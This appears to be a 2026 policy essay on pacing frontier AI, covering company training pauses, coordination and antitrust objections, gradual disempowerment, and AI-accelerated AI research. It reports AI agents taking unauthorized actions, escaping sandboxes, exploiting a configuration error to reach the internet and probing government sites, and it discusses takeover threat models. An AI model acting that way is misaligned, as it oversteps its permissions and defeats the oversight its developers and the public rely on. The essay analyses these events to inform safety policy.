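On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published a fuller plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a misaligned swarm of agents might behave. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

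1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

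Amodei also answered the old question of what anyone would do with the time gained from a pause. He wrote that models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that today's models deceive, cheat and hack well enough to be worth studying. He therefore thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. By "pacing" he meant leaving enough time for safety work, not halting development.

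The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown.

### What the companies did

By then both leading companies had already stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else.

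| Company and time | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Its Mythos model | About four months |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

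Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's summer pause and some of the burdens of being careful. Monitoring its models takes about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and rebuilding the research environment caused "great cost and delays". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the pause only days after Anthropic said its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. It then emerged that Anthropic had also paused some training. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) links that pause to two incidents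 from late July. By September Anthropic had resumed most of the work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

OpenAI paused training again in September. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, as Reuters explains in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's admission that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October. The 11-day pause therefore led to a real improvement, though it may not have been enough. The company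 expects to "hit pause" again, according to Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

While OpenAI's training was stopped, six AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, stresses that it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: controls inside each company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but they did not agree on a common test or auditor, and the accord does not limit how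 fast they may develop AI.

In late November Madison Mills of Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. Some wanted to stop training new ones. VandeHei and Allen (2026) add in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei confirmed part of this on 30 November, when he wrote that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed pretraining. The employees' belief isn't a test result, and they could be wrong even though they know the models well. But if one of these models does serious harm after release, the company won't be able to plead ignorance, because its employees' concern was at least as clear a warning as the testers' unease about GPT-4o.

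Amodei said the purpose of Anthropic's November delay was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", the Associated Press reported. The delay didn't follow an incident. It also didn't depend on rivals doing the same, so it departs from the June condition and moves Anthropic part of the way back to its 2023 promise. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

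### Can a company afford to stop alone?

None of these pauses visibly damaged the company that made it. Anthropic held back Mythos for four months and, by Amodei's estimate, gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. It still raised $81 billion in November, in the largest stock market launch on record. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure.

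Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks in the summer to comply with government export controls. Withdrawing products that customers are using hurts a business more than delaying a training run, but Anthropic survived the suspension comfortably.

A company can pause for weeks, and probably for a few months, without falling too far behind its competitors. If it sees a danger it could fix in that time and carries on anyway, it is unwilling to pause.

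The evidence doesn't extend to a slowdown of a year. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay uses up only part of such a lead, but Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. Even one year would use up a company's whole lead over its American rivals, and probably over Chinese ones too. The companies also kept selling throughout. Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog, notes that Anthropic released one new model ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more ten days before its stock market launch.

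No AI company has tested whether it could survive a year's pause. In September, Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two companies dominated the frontier and that the others would struggle to catch up, yet those others are still in business. This comparison makes pausing look safer than it is, because Google and Meta can live on advertising while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on their models. Still, a company with tens of billions of dollars in new capital could probably survive a year in second or third place. Its investors would hate it and some of its best researchers might leave, so the company might not want to stop even though it probably could.

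A better argument is that stopping alone wouldn't work. A company that pauses keeps control of its own models but has no control over what its rivals build. If the goal is that nobody loses control of a powerful AI, no single company can achieve it, however rich it is or however much it sacrifices. The companies together, or a government with authority over all of them, could do far more, so their failure to act looks like unwillingness, unless agreeing to slow down and checking that everyone complies would be too difficult.

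Competition explains why a company might keep developing models while its rivals do, but it doesn't excuse running a test without monitoring or releasing a model that the company's own staff think is unsafe. A company can avoid both without its rivals' cooperation.

### Objections to slowing down together

David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's proposals obvious "regulatory capture", in which an industry's big firms shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues, as quoted by VandeHei and Allen, that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of regulation, while the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that the rules would strangle new companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but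 observes that Amodei's company is winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself.

The race model gives these critics some support. In the example above, full precautions by everyone raise the leader's payoff by 0.6 and the follower's by only 0.3, because the leader is still ahead at the end. The leading company therefore has the most to gain from keeping the current order, though the danger is still real and the follower gains too. According to Tech Trenches, the law Amodei wants would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not affect most of the small custom models Sacks worries about. But it would still cover a start-up trying to reach the frontier, so the objection holds there. That is a good reason to let someone other than the leading companies write the limits.

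Tech Trenches also points out that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's delay, because they never saw the original start date for pretraining and will not see the new one. Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in a stock market filing in October. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did move something, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. That is some reassurance about this delay, but rivals deciding whether to slow down need more. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Outside evaluators working inside each company could provide some of that information if they had enough access.

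President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. Amodei (2026) shares some of this worry. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

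If the American lead is 6 to 12 months, the United States can slow down by less than that and stay ahead, so the objection limits how long a slowdown can last more than it rules one out. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, considers the lead more comfortable than Amodei does. Export controls on chips might widen it, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a wider lead makes the leader safer. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a later model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the loss from a catastrophe can exceed the prize for winning. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its supply of chips is cut.

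The two results are compatible because one concerns how careful the leader is and the other whether the follower keeps racing. Together they suggest that chip controls need to be accompanied by a serious effort to share evidence of danger. In September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers.

Checking compliance with a treaty would be harder. The newspaper compares the problem with the 1963 ban on nuclear tests, which covered the atmosphere, space and the sea but left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre training a more powerful model looks much like one answering customers' questions. For an agreement between states, the cost of verification might therefore raise C above R, at least until someone invents a better way to detect training.

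The last objection is that a joint slowdown might violate antitrust law, which exists to stop competitors from agreeing not to compete. An agreement to develop products more slowly can look like that, even if the motive is safety. According to Lawfare, real and perceived legal uncertainty discourages cooperation on safety, especially when the proposal is a joint pause. Amodei asked for a waiver so that companies could discuss limits on their pace. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks without an exemption.

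Antitrust law makes it harder for companies to agree among themselves to slow down, but it gives the government little excuse for inaction, since the government could change the law or impose limits itself. Companies that follow a legal limit on how fast they develop AI don't need a deal with their rivals. The government has already kept models off the market by suspending Anthropic's models and making OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

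### What would change the incentive

A binding rule for every leading developer would help most, because it removes the reward for overtaking. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, even though the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. A domestic law would not solve the problem of competition with China, but it would stop American companies from using up the American lead by racing one another. To work, the law needs inspections and penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. In the worked example, the follower gains almost 0.3 by breaking an agreement, so an expected penalty smaller than that would not deter it.

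Voluntary measures can help a little. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which careful companies attract better staff and customers and so push others to copy them. He says that when recruits tell other companies which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, those companies almost always take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz agrees that this happens but replies that Anthropic has to race to stay influential, which encourages others to race too. In the model's terms, reputation reduces how much safety slows a company down, while a stronger competitor narrows the leader's lead. No one knows which effect is larger. The White House accord is similarly weak, because a company that signs it and then cuts corners risks little more than embarrassment.

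More efficient safety work would also reduce the pressure. If monitoring used a twentieth as much computing power as the system it monitors, instead of a fifth, a careful company would fall behind more slowly. This is one of the few remedies that a company can develop alone and then share with its rivals without hurting itself, because every rival that adopts it becomes less dangerous.

OpenAI took a riskier step by publishing its progress over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in the hope that companies would adopt a common metric. It would like to use that metric to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and eventually to limit how far AI surpasses people. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities, so publishing the figures could make the race worse if no agreement follows. They also recognised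 that secrecy hinders trust, and no company will accept a limit on capability unless it can see that its rivals are keeping to it.

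## Gradual handover of the economy and the state to AI

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, disaster comes from the AI that finishes first. People could also lose control gradually, without any AI seizing power. Suppose a bank lets AI decide on loans, a hospital lets it read scans, and a ministry lets it assess benefit claims. Each hands over the work because the AI is cheaper or better, and each may be right to. After enough years of this, AI makes so many of the decisions that people can't go back to making them themselves.

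*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave its name to this threat model, an extreme form of passive loss of control. As Chin and colleagues point out, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. No single developer could return an economy to human hands, so here C is what doing so would cost a state, or several states together, and R is the most they could pay.

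### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people steer large institutions partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to function, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This safeguard is easy to overlook because nobody designed it. AI that replaces human work and thought weakens both this safeguard and deliberate control.

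Firms need workers and have to pay them, and the way workers spend their wages guides what firms produce. If AI does most of the work, wages become a smaller part of all income, and ordinary people have less influence over what the economy produces. They might still get richer. Kulveit and colleagues therefore distinguish relative disempowerment, where people may live well but have a shrinking share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, where they can no longer get even what they need to live.

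Culture depends on people to make it and pass it on, so a belief that badly harms its holders tends to have fewer people left to spread it. Once AI systems write, recommend and discuss much of what people read, ideas can spread for other reasons, such as how well they hold attention. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for a small-scale version of this in real conversations with chatbots. It counts users as disempowered if relying on the AI distorts their view of reality, gives them value judgements that aren't really theirs, or leads them to act against their values. Merely deferring to the AI does not count. The paper also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone, so the early stages may be hard to spot because a person will still hold the job.

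The state needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its decisions, and soldiers and police to enforce them. Even a dictator has to worry that the army will refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that gets its revenue, administration and force from AI has less reason to keep its citizens content, even if it still holds elections.

*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, compares such a state to countries that live on oil revenue. It argues that these countries have little incentive to look after their citizens because they depend little on their work. The paper exaggerates in claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty, which is plainly untrue of Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia is a better example of relative disempowerment, since many of its citizens live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed. Norway, by contrast, was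 a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The institutions a country has before the money arrives seem to matter a great deal.

People usually use one institution to correct another, as when voters get a government to restrain an industry. Kulveit and colleagues think this will work less well if all institutions drift away from human interests at once, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which shape the economy in turn. For example, a government could prevent poverty by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needs them.

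### Would well-behaved AI prevent it?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar scenario six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works best on goals that can be measured quickly. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. In Christiano's scenario, AI makes trial and error more powerful, so society gets much better at reaching measurable goals but makes much less progress on the others. The police reduce reported crime, eventually by suppressing complaints, and companies raise their profits by manipulating customers.

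For a while people can fix this by choosing better measures. Eventually the fixing becomes too complex for them and they need AI for that too, which again works towards something measurable. Christiano expects "genuine ambiguity" among educated people about whether things are going badly, since many of them really will be getting richer. (The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which is closer to a takeover.)

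In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a loss of control that does not depend on bad measures, which he calls enfeeblement. A civilisation survives because each generation learns what the previous one knew. If machines can do the work, years of study seem pointless to any one person, but if everyone gives up studying, nobody will understand how the civilisation runs. Russell thinks the solution is cultural, because people would have to keep valuing ability and independence when they no longer needed them to get by.

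Making AI try to do what people want would reduce the dangers in these three accounts to different degrees. Christiano describes what happens if researchers fail to do this, so success would remove much of the danger he describes. It would do little about enfeeblement, which could happen even with perfectly obedient machines. It would only partly prevent the loss Kulveit and colleagues describe, because workers can lose the bargaining power they had when a factory needed them, even if the factory's AI does exactly what the owner asks.

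### How unwilling becomes unable

Suppose the largest sacrifice a society could make to regain control is 10 units. Regaining control takes a sacrifice of 2 units in the first year, and the sacrifice needed doubles every year. Suppose also that the society becomes willing to sacrifice more as the harm becomes clearer.

| Year | Cost of regaining control (C) | What society will pay (B) | Most it could pay (R) | Result |
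|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 | Unwillingness |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 10 | Unwillingness |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 10 | Unwillingness |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 10 | Exhausted capacity |

The society had the means to act in any of the first three years. It never refuses to respond, but it responds too late each time. In the third year it offers 6, which would have been more than enough in the first or second. In the fourth it is willing to give everything it has, but that is no longer enough.

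The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. In general, if the cost starts at C₁ and grows by a factor g each year, control remains affordable in year n as long as C₁ × gⁿ⁻¹ ≤ R. Doubling R to 20 keeps control affordable for only one more year. Slowing the growth of the cost from 100% to 25% a year, with R still at 10, keeps it affordable for five more, since the cost is about 9.5 in the eighth year and 11.9 in the ninth. Slowing the growth therefore helps much more than saving up for a big correction later.

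R can change too. AI may make a society much richer, and if R also doubled every year, the society would always have enough to regain control. But new wealth raises R only if the society can direct it towards regaining control, which may not be possible if the wealth belongs to people who like things as they are. And if R falls by 2 a year because the state loses skilled staff and tax revenue, the society has two years to act instead of three.

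C could grow for several reasons. People lose skills they don't use, so a ministry that wants to assess claims by hand has to train assessors first. Alternatives disappear, as when the last firm that printed the paper forms closes. Other systems come to depend on the AI, so switching it off in one office stops work in ten others. Some groups also come to defend the arrangement, such as the companies that sell it, the agencies that have cut their budgets because of it, and the citizens who like getting an answer in a minute.

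In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagines an extreme case in which people have delegated almost everything to 100 billion AI workers. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. Most of those "doing anything in the world" would be AIs that didn't want it reversed.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

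AI's harms are probably harder to see than the car's. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) observes that even AI's present effects on society are difficult to assess, because they are spread unevenly over many people and mixed up with the effects of other changes. But researchers have been describing gradual disempowerment for years, whereas nobody described suburbs and traffic jams to the royal commission. These descriptions are only a weak cue, because they offer a plausible story about the future rather than knowledge of it.

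### Skill loss among doctors

Lost skills are the easiest of these harms to measure, and the best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy. The doctor (an endoscopist) passes a camera through the patient's bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths. After that, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced.

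The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, working without it, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. When the doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is still below the original 28.4%, though chance could explain that difference.

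The study has serious limits. It compares two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients off their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period as in the first. A different mix of patients, or doctors with less time for each, might explain some of the fall. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The doctors also found no fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in the second period. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skills this way.

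A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it, a difference well within chance. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the change from 31.9% to 36.3% was not significant.

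Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Their suggestion is plausible, but some of the Norwegian trainees did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and the trial could have missed a modest loss.

If they are right, this kind of skill loss adds little to C, because a veteran who has grown careless can recover by working without AI for a while. C rises much more if the people who would replace the veterans were never trained. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) raises this concern about software, where people still have to check and maintain what AI writes, while employers cut the junior jobs in which people learn how. The immediate savings hide the loss, which becomes obvious only when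 the older experts leave. Neither colonoscopy study could detect this problem, since everyone in them already knew how to work without AI.

### Would people notice and stop?

Good advice from AI is one reason for optimism. If everyone had an honest and capable AI adviser, the advisers would surely point out that people were losing influence and help them agree on a response. Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing the problem isn't enough, because people would also be losing influence over the institutions they would use to respond.

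Honest advice doesn't remove the incentive either. A factory owner's adviser can truthfully say that automation will weaken workers everywhere if all owners adopt it, but that this owner will go bankrupt without it. Competing AI developers and states face the same problem. Christiano expects that some countries will "really put on the brakes" and then fall behind economically and militarily. Advisers would help more if they made agreements easier to negotiate and check, which would lower C. The optimists have a good answer to the fear that nobody will understand what is happening, but their answer is weaker on the fear that whoever holds back first will lose to competitors.

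Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out politics. In it, society slides towards disaster almost unopposed, and every feedback makes matters worse. Real societies argue, organise and fight back, possibly before the harm arrives. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and the expectation of powerful AI could likewise set off conflicts that change its course.

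This criticism is fair and makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that people would end up in control. Christiano's story already includes popular movements for reform, which fail because they are badly aimed. Protest also works partly by withdrawing something that others need, so a strike is a much smaller threat to a railway that doesn't need drivers. Jedlička's feedback would therefore be strongest early, when, according to the model, it would also be easiest to act on.

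Another objection is that delegating a decision does not mean losing control over it. People routinely delegate to doctors, pilots and civil servants. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. Until then, they may still have the right to decide, an alternative to the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of corporation for AI agents, accepts that AIs might come to control much of the economy but argues that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

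The objection is correct about most delegation today. A bank that dislikes its loan software can revoke the decision to use it and go back to loan officers, as long as it can find some. But a right to revoke is useful only to someone who has the means to exercise it. Christiano imagines military leaders who discover that they have lost control when they issue an order and nothing happens. A legislature could likewise keep its legal power to ban an AI system that runs the tax office but be unable to use it, because the country would have no revenue the next month. The delegation would then be irrevocable in practice. The best evidence that a delegation is still revocable is that people have recently taken the work back, at least for a trial period, and were able to do it.

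In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, but argue that its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. If they are right, offices will hand over their decisions slowly, and C may grow by about 25% a year instead of doubling.

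That would be good news, but slow institutions are also slow to correct mistakes, and extra time doesn't help if a legislature needs all of it to notice a problem and pass a law. The gap between kinds of task could also make Christiano's problem worse, since AI would take over the checkable parts of a job first and the parts that are hard to measure would get less attention. Kapoor and colleagues call for institutional reform and more resilience, so they want some of the same things as people who fear gradual disempowerment.

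### Acting while it is cheap

If gradual handover is a problem at present, the problem seems to be that organisations are unwilling to take decisions back from AI. Most still could, and the evidence that they will one day be unable to is mainly theoretical. In the model, the best early remedies stop C from growing, so the remedies below target the causes of growth described above.

| What raises the cost | Early remedy | Why it fails late |
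|---|---|---|
| Lost skills | Keep training juniors and have experts regularly work without AI | Few people are left who could teach |
| Removed alternatives | Keep a second supplier or a manual procedure that works | Rebuilding takes years, and the service can't stop in the meantime |
| Dependence | Limit how many essential services rely on one system, and practise switching it off | A shutdown does more immediate harm than the AI |
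| New interests that defend the arrangement | Grant permissions that expire unless someone renews them | Those who profit can block a repeal |

Kulveit and colleagues would start by measuring how much influence people still have, so that a decline becomes visible. They also propose limits on AI, such as human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI's earnings, along with ways to strengthen people's influence, such as faster and more representative democratic procedures. They regard many of the limits as stopgaps. A country that keeps people in jobs that AI does better pays for it every year, and the pressure to drop the limits grows as AI improves and other countries use it freely.

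*Position* argues that governments must pass AI taxes early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Acting early makes sense, but the tax could backfire. A state that depends on revenue from AI has the same reason to neglect its people as one that depends on revenue from oil, and it also has a new reason to protect the AI. The tax would be safer if the law required part of the revenue to go directly to citizens and made that requirement hard to change. A legislature is more likely to agree to this while it still needs citizens' work and taxes.

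Collingridge's dilemma means that people must accept the drawbacks of early remedies before they know whether the remedies are needed. A hospital that makes its doctors work without AI one day a week may miss some growths that the AI would have caught. Keeping a manual procedure and staff who can run it is easier to justify, because they are also useful when the software fails or its supplier goes out of business.

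## AI systems that build their successors

AI companies are also handing their own work to AI, including building the next AI. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems help build more capable systems, which then do the same. In its full form, an AI designs, trains and tests its successor without human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called this "dangerous and ill-advised" in November and said that today's AI can't do it but might be able to soon.

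In this threat model, people lose control because each new model is built before they understand the previous one. This can happen even if the models don't resist anyone and aren't unusually hard to study.

### From writing code to closing the loop

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which is deciding what to try and interpreting the results. AI has taken over much of the engineering and is moving into research. At each step in the table, AI takes over something that people decided at the step before.

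| Step | What the AI does | What people still decide | What companies save by handing that over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests pieces of code, which a person copies | How to write, run and fix the whole program | Most of the hours spent programming |
| 2 | Writes, runs and corrects whole programs | Which experiment to run, how to run it, and whether the code is good enough | The time spent carrying out experiments and reviewing code |
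| 3 | Runs experiments towards a goal that someone has set | Which questions matter and which results to trust | The time spent choosing between ideas |
| 4 | Chooses the experiments and interprets them | Whether to train the next model and put it to work | The last wait for a person |
| 5 | Designs, trains and tests its successor | Nothing, unless they step in | |

As AI speeds up the rest of the work, human decisions take up a larger share of the time. Suppose a model takes 20 weeks to build, with 15 weeks of work that AI can do and 5 weeks of human decisions. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the total falls to 6.5 weeks, and people account for 5 of them. Even infinitely fast AI could not get the total below 5 weeks unless the developer removed people from the decisions.

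Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. Once Claude was writing most of the code, human review became a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too, and Anthropic calculates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. The reviewer is useful, but the pressure to speed up falls on the checks that slow a company down most, and these are often the ones it uses to keep control.

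### How much Claude does at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, though people still directed and reviewed much of the work. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) showed that an eightfold rise could mean either that coding became at least 23 times faster and extra code is worth little without other work, or that coding sped up much less and extra code is worth a lot.

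Claude's judgement is harder to measure. In April Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

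Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had its models suggest the next step. Its best model in April improved on the researcher's choice 64% of the time, according to another Claude model that judged the suggestions. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Even so, Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development by Anthropic's own index, up from under 1% in February, Tech Trenches reports.

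### METR's estimate

The best outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

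The main public evidence that AI is speeding up AI development is an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, mostly by assisting researchers, since AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to model training on its own.

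Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the details would have shown others how to go faster. That is a sensible worry in a race, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

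In informal polls, employees estimated their own speed-up at as much as twelvefold, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index also has a weakness. It covers tasks with answers that are easy to verify, and a company's benchmark scores can improve twice as fast without its products doing the same. Tech Trenches complains that for most of the year Anthropic's newest model was the one to avoid in everyday programming.

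Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress sped up by AI, which is met if the company either observes or expects the speed-up. In August, the company said in a public report that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the company was less sure in the private version. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

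On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models. Acting on a forecast is right for an early warning, since a warning that comes after the acceleration leaves less time to respond. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks the observed speed may be enough by itself. Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

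### When studying a model takes longer than replacing it

Suppose researchers need three months to understand a new model well enough to trust it with important work. Suppose also that the time between new models shrinks from six months to three and then to six weeks, and that each model starts helping to build the next as soon as it is finished.

| Model | Finished | Understood | Successor finished |
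|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | Month 3 | Month 6 |
| B | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 9 |
| C | Month 9 | Month 12 | Month 10.5 |

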